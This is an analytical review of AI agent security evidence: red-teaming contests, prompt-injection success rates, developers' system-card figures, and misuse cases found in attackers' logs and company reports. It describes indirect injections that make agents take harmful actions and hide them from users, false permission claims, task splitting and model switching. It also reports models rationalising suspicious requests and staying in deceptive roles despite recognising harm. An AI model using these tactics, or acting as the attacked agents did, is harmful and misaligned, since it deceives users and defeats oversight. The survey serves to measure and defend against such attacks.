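*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest held in March and April 2025 by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 scenarios, and caused over 62,000 policy violations. In one scenario, entrants had to obtain other patients' records from an agent acting as a medical clerk, whose rules forbade it to reveal them. An automated judge assessed the attempts first, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

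Those totals give about 3.4% per attempt. The published average is 12.7%, apparently because it is calculated per user session, which can contain several attempts.

| Kind of violation | User attacks the agent directly | Attack hidden in outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
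| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect injections succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks, as one would expect if safety training mostly teaches models to refuse suspicious users. However, the two columns cover different scenarios, so some of the gap may come from the attacks' goals rather than their route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, where attacks sent through the chat rarely worked and attacks that arrived through tools and external content worked more often.

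The contest is best known for success rates near 100%, which come from a different calculation. The organisers took up to five strong attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, replayed them against 19 models, and counted the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. That share was between 20% and 60% after one attack, depending on the model, and close to 100% for most models after ten.

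An agent can reach that figure while resisting most attacks, because one success in ten tries is enough to count a scenario as broken. Each attack had also already succeeded against some model in the contest. The result shows that a large library of working attacks contains at least one that works in almost every scenario, but a newcomer would not necessarily succeed almost every time.

### Acting for the attacker and hiding it

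A second competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), required an attack to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Earlier tests did not require this concealment. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

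Users could find the harmful action in the agent's log of tool calls, but the logs are long and few people would read them. If the agent mentions the attack in its reply, the user has a chance to undo the damage.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the target action by comparing its tool calls with the target call. A language model judged whether the reply hid the action, scoring it from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the reply had to score more than 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, two used only the model, and seven used only the program. In those seven, an attack succeeded if the agent took the action, whether or not the reply hid it.

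The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding, and eight required the agent to operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. The reported results for each model exclude four scenarios that came from an opening round.

| Model | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
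| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Part of Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from replies that gave the attack away. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus's reply hid the attack in only 24% of the cases where it acted, which implies that it acted in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Opus's when the attack has to stay hidden, but about eight times if the action alone counts.

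Participants could try an attack, look at the response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts, and 13% of those submissions succeeded. The rates in the table count unsubmitted attempts as failures, so they measure success per attempt rather than per submission.

Participants knew more than a stranger planting text on a web page would. They saw the whole conversation so far and the exact tool call they had to trigger, but they had only one turn, so they couldn't escalate gradually. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given what participants knew, but a more skilled or persistent attacker could still exceed the rates. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. By the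 end, they had successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 counted scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

The choice of tactic mattered less than the choice of model. Dziemian and colleagues had language models sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Text imitating the agent's private reasoning succeeded most often (4.3%), followed by telling the agent to suppress its doubts (4.1%) and by promises and threats (4.0%), compared with an average of about 3.2% over all attempts. Imitated reasoning also did well in the 2025 contest. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion offer a possible explanation, which is that models seem to identify the speaker largely by style. But most of the models in the 2026 competition ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and the same trick may work differently on a model that is doing its own reasoning.

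### Which human-written attacks carry over

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, on all the competition's models and two others. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% | 44–81% |
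| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

An attack that beats a robust model usually beats weaker ones, but the reverse is rare. The 2025 contest showed the same pattern. However, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than if each had been developed independently.

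One family of attacks in the paper worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This seems to contradict another of the paper's findings, that 95 attacks the researchers published had succeeded on Qwen but failed on every closed model.

The broad family consists of 63 nearly identical submissions that present the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the planted instructions look like privileged commands. One participant wrote all 63, adapting a single readable idea to half the scenarios with small edits. The researchers found the family by grouping successful attacks, so the count leaves out failures and can't be used to calculate a success rate.

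The researchers selected the 95 attacks in the opposite direction, publishing them because they failed on closed models and so were safe to release. The set therefore can't be used to estimate how often human-written attacks fail to transfer. The two findings are compatible, since some readable attacks exploit habits that many models share and others exploit a weakness of one model.

Hofer and colleagues optimised GCG strings on a small Qwen model, and almost none worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weak source model may explain much of this poor transfer, whether or not the text is gibberish, because human-written attacks on a much larger Qwen model also failed on Claude. A fair test of gradient attacks would need strings optimised on a model as robust as the target, and developers don't release the weights of most such models.

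### Anthropic's figures

Developers publish their own robustness results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 dates from September and is unusually specific about injections. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The first row shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The other rows show the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

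| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Stored attacks from human competitions | 15 | 1.0% | – |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, an automated attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 31 broken | 2.05%, 18 broken |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 38 broken | 12.80%, 36 broken |
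| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 broken | 0.07%, 2 broken |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Professional testers' attacks, developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%, 10 broken | 0%, none broken |

Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic also used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. No attack got past both safeguards in 110 scenarios. Anthropic chose the scenarios itself, and even if they were a random sample of all the situations an agent meets, the result would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

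Another complication is that Fable 5.1 didn't answer many of the requests. When a separate classifier detects a risk related to hacking or biology, Anthropic's system passes the request to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the classifier had already removed the requests that most resembled hacking, so the remaining attacks may have been weaker. The 56.87% is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself, though it is a fair measure of what a customer would get without the probes.

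Anthropic has published less about jailbreaks of agents. It reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a coding environment, but the test used 61 plain requests, run ten times each, with no attempt at persuasion. It also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though there may be less serious ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported in June that somebody had bypassed the previous model's restriction on cyberattacks within days of the model's release.

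### OpenAI, Google and what the figures leave out

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures the model's training alone. OpenAI also runs classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and looks for abuse after the fact, so the overall protection against a single request is probably better than 91.5% suggests. Protection could be much worse against someone who can rephrase and try again, and a refusal rate over a set of requests can't show by how much. OpenAI says that Astra is also more robust over longer interactions, and that it relied on both internal and external jailbreak testers.

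The most recent comparison for Google comes from Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's card. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any model from a developer other than Anthropic, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. The rates for most of the other developers' models were between 24% and 53%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% on an earlier version of the test, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

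These comparisons between companies are rough. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without injection-specific protection and, as Anthropic understands it, ran the other companies' models through their public services, which may add safeguards. Anthropic doesn't publish the attacks or say how much computing power it used to train Shade, and it reports no Shade results for competitors' models. Readers therefore can't reproduce the tests or tell whether another developer's agent would have resisted the same attacker better.

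Anthropic said in its June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both claims can be true, because a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another. The CAISS researchers found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

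In September, Anthropic disclosed that earlier cards had mislabelled some runs as "without thinking". The runs had used the model's reasoning mode because a default setting had changed.

### Do falling rates mean lasting robustness?

Published attack success rates have fallen fast. In November 2025, the success rate of Gray Swan's stored attacks against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. People in the competition had succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts on the same model. The benchmark rate is higher because a benchmark keeps the attacks that worked. By April 2026, the success rate against Claude Mythos Preview was near zero even after 100 attempts on Gray Swan's 2025 collection, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card.

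One explanation is that the models got better at resisting injections in general. Another is that they became familiar with these attacks or very similar ones. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models to help it improve its defences. A developer that trained on these would do well on later tests drawn from the same competitions, but some of that improvement might not extend to new kinds of attack.

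The choice of models also lowers the rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic reports results only for models that people hadn't attacked in the competitions that supplied the test, because a model does worse on attacks written specifically for it and the comparison would be unfair. The benchmark therefore measures how well attacks transfer from other models. The 2026 competition showed that attacks on weaker models seldom work on stronger ones, so a robust new model should get a low rate even if a determined person could break it directly.

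Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison, gave the rate as 4.8%. The added attacks probably account for at least part of the increase, although Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so some requests now went to an older model.

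Changing the attacker mattered much more. Gray Swan trained the first version of Shade on the 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, and ran it unchanged against the newer ones. It then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. The models below had their reasoning mode on. The percentages are out of 200 attempts per scenario.

| Model | First Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
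|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The second and third columns show results for the same Opus 5 model, but they differ by a factor of 34, so the 2.68% is not a property of the model alone. The smallest model in the table was also the most robust, which fits the competitions' finding that capability and robustness are only weakly related.

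The 90.93% figure doesn't predict the success of real attacks either, because Gray Swan trained Shade, the attacker, on the same 40 scenarios it used to measure success. A criminal usually can't practise on a copy of the victim's task, and repeated failures might attract attention. Anthropic calls the set-up highly permissive and treats it as a stress test. It now plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding benchmark, which is a good decision because a test on which every model scores near zero can't detect a regression.

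Some of the progress still looks real. In computer-use tests, Shade broke 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, according to an unofficial summary by SuperAlign. Against Fable 5.1 it broke 2 of 14, or about 14%. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, but automated attackers have generally become stronger, so this is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Models also differ widely against the same attacker, as Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 do in the table, and a weak attacker can't explain such differences.

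A newer difficulty is that models may notice they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent might ignore a planted email because it suspects a test, then obey a similar one in a real inbox. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards against misuse are as robust as those of 5.1, although they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. If both statements are true, most of the requests it no longer blocks were harmless.

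## Attacks recorded in real use

Evidence about uninvited attacks, which competitions don't cover, comes from prompt logs that attackers left exposed, AI companies' reports on accounts they banned, and security researchers' disclosures of flaws in products already in use. These sources describe methods and outcomes, but they can't give an attack success rate because none includes every attempt.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

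In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of logs from attackers' own computers. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a history of prompts on the machine where they run. The attackers had exposed these files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't say how many attackers or prompts it covers. Its analysts didn't count how often each technique appeared or worked, so their statement that a simple claim of permission was enough "most of the time" is a judgement. They give numbers only for individual cases, such as five sessions by a bulk-email operator and 64 by a Brazilian Portuguese speaker testing websites.

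The analysts found no sophisticated encoding and no elaborate tricks. The main approaches were these:

| Approach | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of ownership | The Brazilian operator said that a site or server was their own | The assistant went on to attack its passwords |
| Claim that the work is a competition | A Chinese speaker used this label for what seemed to be live camera services | The assistant found a way to view recordings, but failed to take over a server |
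| Standing permission in saved memory | A fraud operator recorded that every target was approved in advance | The claim applied to every later session, and the operator built a scam chatbot |
| Splitting the work | A toolkit called Hephaestus divided intrusions among more than a dozen agents and described their tasks in neutral words | The operators broke into several organisations with little or no sign of refusals |
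| Changing the model | An operator attacking Telegram apps met refusals | An uncensored model did the work |

In the bulk-email case, the operator wanted to send fake account notices to millions of old addresses, and the model objected that this was close to phishing. It dropped the objection after a single claim from the operator, that the recipients were former users of his own website. The names of the data files pointed to other companies, but the model made up its own innocent explanation for them.

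OpenAI has compared spotting a false claim of authority to detecting a lie without the necessary context. In this case, the model had some of that context but generated a reason to discount it.

Claims of permission didn't always work. Some models asked for written authorisation or the address of a bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The Brazilian operator's assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website or build a fake form for stealing passwords, but in other conversations it accepted a brief claim of ownership. Inconsistent refusals help an attacker who can ask again, and Axios reports that some attackers opened a new session partway through a task to get round restrictions.

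A refusal can also come too late. One person said they were stress-testing their home network, and the model gave them a basic tool for flooding a target with traffic. The tool already worked by the time the model began to object strongly, after the conversation had turned to Android TVs, nearly 2,000 of which the person seems to have controlled.

Cisco Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. The logs support this for the cases it describes, but they overstate the problem in one respect. Some users may have been telling the truth about being authorised, and a model that helps an authorised tester has done what its developer wants. One set of files appeared to come from a legitimate researcher in a private bug-bounty programme, and the analysts often couldn't tell whether a user had a client's consent. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos acknowledged the difficulty to Axios, saying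 that the models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

Two of the cases provide no evidence about jailbreaks. An operator who stole login credentials from 54 systems had written instruction files for an AI assistant, but the analysts recovered no conversations, so they can't know whether the model refused. Another operator secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers and used AI on the same servers, but the recovered conversations don't connect the AI to the mining tools.

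### Misuse reports from AI companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes the same approaches being used well beyond hacking. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score radio journalists on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring. In a Chinese police surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

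Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was developing malware. Its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces over later sessions, although Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these requests. The Hacker News (2025) describes a similar case at OpenAI, in which accounts apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals were refused, then asked for separate blocks of code and assembled them themselves. None of the code was malicious on its own.

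A model's refusal rate for openly malicious requests therefore doesn't measure how well it resists this kind of attack. A guardrail that examines one request at a time may have no reason to block any of them, and making it better at recognising harmful language wouldn't help much. The defender would have to connect requests across sessions, or across accounts if the attacker uses several.

A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The system message looked like that of an ordinary role-play service, so the deception was not visible from inside the conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness, the model's private reasoning identified the harm, but the model still replied in character. Chowdhury and colleagues had found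 that role-play can weaken a model's refusal while leaving its recognition of harm largely intact. The dating case looks similar, though nobody examined the model's activations.

The attacks in Google's reports also mostly use invented roles. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives expert personas as its example of a jailbreak. One hacking group told Gemini to act as a security expert and used invented scenarios to look for flaws in routers and other devices. The Android program PROMPTSPY contained a fixed prompt that gave the model a harmless role and instructions to work out positions on a screen. The program used the answers to tap and swipe on the victim's phone.

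In another case recorded by Google, a user asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system, and Gemini declined. The user then claimed to be taking part in a security competition, got useful help, and kept using that pretext for several weeks. This is about as close as field evidence comes to the paired controls that Wei and colleagues used. However, it is only one exchange, and because Gemini samples its replies, it might have answered the original request on a second try.

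Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that in early 2026 attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security logic of frontier models. The apparent conflict with Cisco Talos's view arises because the two groups were looking at different things. Google was discussing attacks on AI systems themselves, where criminals had turned to planting malicious code in the software around the model. Attackers don't need a breakthrough to persuade a model to help with work that security professionals also do.

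### When the attacker changes the model

A refused request counts as a failed attack in a laboratory test, but in real use the attacker may take the request elsewhere, as the Telegram operator did. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI can see that refusal, but it is harder for the company to follow what the person did with other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

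Anthropic found one group that had automated the switch to other models. The group ran a platform for life-science researchers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and some of those researchers worked on making viruses more dangerous. The platform's developer used more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude.

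The AI company Zhipu tried to use Claude Fable to collect answers to hacking challenges, but gave up because the cyber safeguards got in the way. It moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu could still turn to other models.

### Injections against deployed agents

Most of these cases are jailbreaks, but Anthropic also describes real indirect prompt injections. A Russian-speaking criminal group planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used to run automated evaluations. The system disclosed its credentials, including keys to several companies' models. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, repeating one method with small changes for each target. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the companies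 lost anything.

The group reused one idea, much like the competition entrant who adapted a single attack to 21 scenarios. Besides the injection, the damage also depended on the evaluation system's access to live credentials. Keeping credentials in a separate service, as Deep and colleagues advise, would have left much less to steal.

In June 2026, *BioShocking AI* (Underhill, 2026) reported that researchers at LayerX had found a way to trick AI browsers into bypassing their guardrails. An AI browser acts on pages that strangers wrote, so the user doesn't control all the context it uses to evaluate an action. The disclosure is evidence that deployed agents have this weakness, but not that anyone has used it against the public.

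Disclosures are also hard to compare. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It has proposed a framework and opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Gradient-optimised suffixes in the field

None of the three long reports, from Cisco Talos, Anthropic and Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes an attacker using a gradient-optimised suffix. Companies and researchers have published much more about misuse, so a documented case may exist elsewhere.

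One AI lab's trial-and-error search is the closest thing to an optimised attack in these reports. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train their own models on the full text. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting that text. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. It wanted the hidden reasoning rather than forbidden content, and it couldn't have used Claude's gradients because the weights are secret. Anthropic publishes only a sample of the techniques, so some of the others could have been strings of odd tokens.

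Criminals have good practical reasons to ignore GCG. A false claim of permission takes a few seconds to type, whereas a GCG search takes far longer and the strings it finds often fail to transfer to closed models. An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its refusals permanently, as Arditi and colleagues did, or download a version with them already removed.

GCG makes more sense against an agent that someone else runs on an open-weight model. The attacker can download the same model to compute gradients but can't alter the copy the agent uses. Anthropic and Google would probably not see such an attack, because their reports draw largely on activity involving their own models.

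### What the records leave out

The logs come from attackers who exposed them by mistake, so anyone careful enough to delete their files is missing. Not all of the recorded attackers were beginners, since the Hephaestus operators ran a complex system. The collection also favours coding agents that save prompts to disk, so an attacker who sent optimised strings from a private script might leave nothing that the analysts would recognise.

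Companies publish a selection of the misuse they detect. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It also warns that skilled attackers are less likely to be caught because they hide their intent in requests that look harmless. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved its Fable or Mythos models, so the cases are weak evidence about its strongest safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly covers scams and covert influence campaigns, where much of the work is ordinary writing that may not require a jailbreak.

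Selection for novelty could also make successful suffix attacks more likely to be reported. A criminal's successful use of a gradient-optimised suffix would be unusual, so a company looking for notable examples would have a reason to publish it. Anthropic's report includes no such case, which is slight evidence that these attacks on Claude are rare or rarely succeed.

Some attempts may go unnoticed because a perplexity filter can block a gibberish string before the model sees it, and the company may record only a blocked request. But filtering can't easily explain why Cisco Talos found no such strings, because a prompt history on the attacker's machine should include refused requests. More likely, the people in that collection didn't try them.

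Criminals' preference for quick lies about having permission doesn't show how well GCG works in the laboratory, because an attack that nobody tried in real use has no success rate there.
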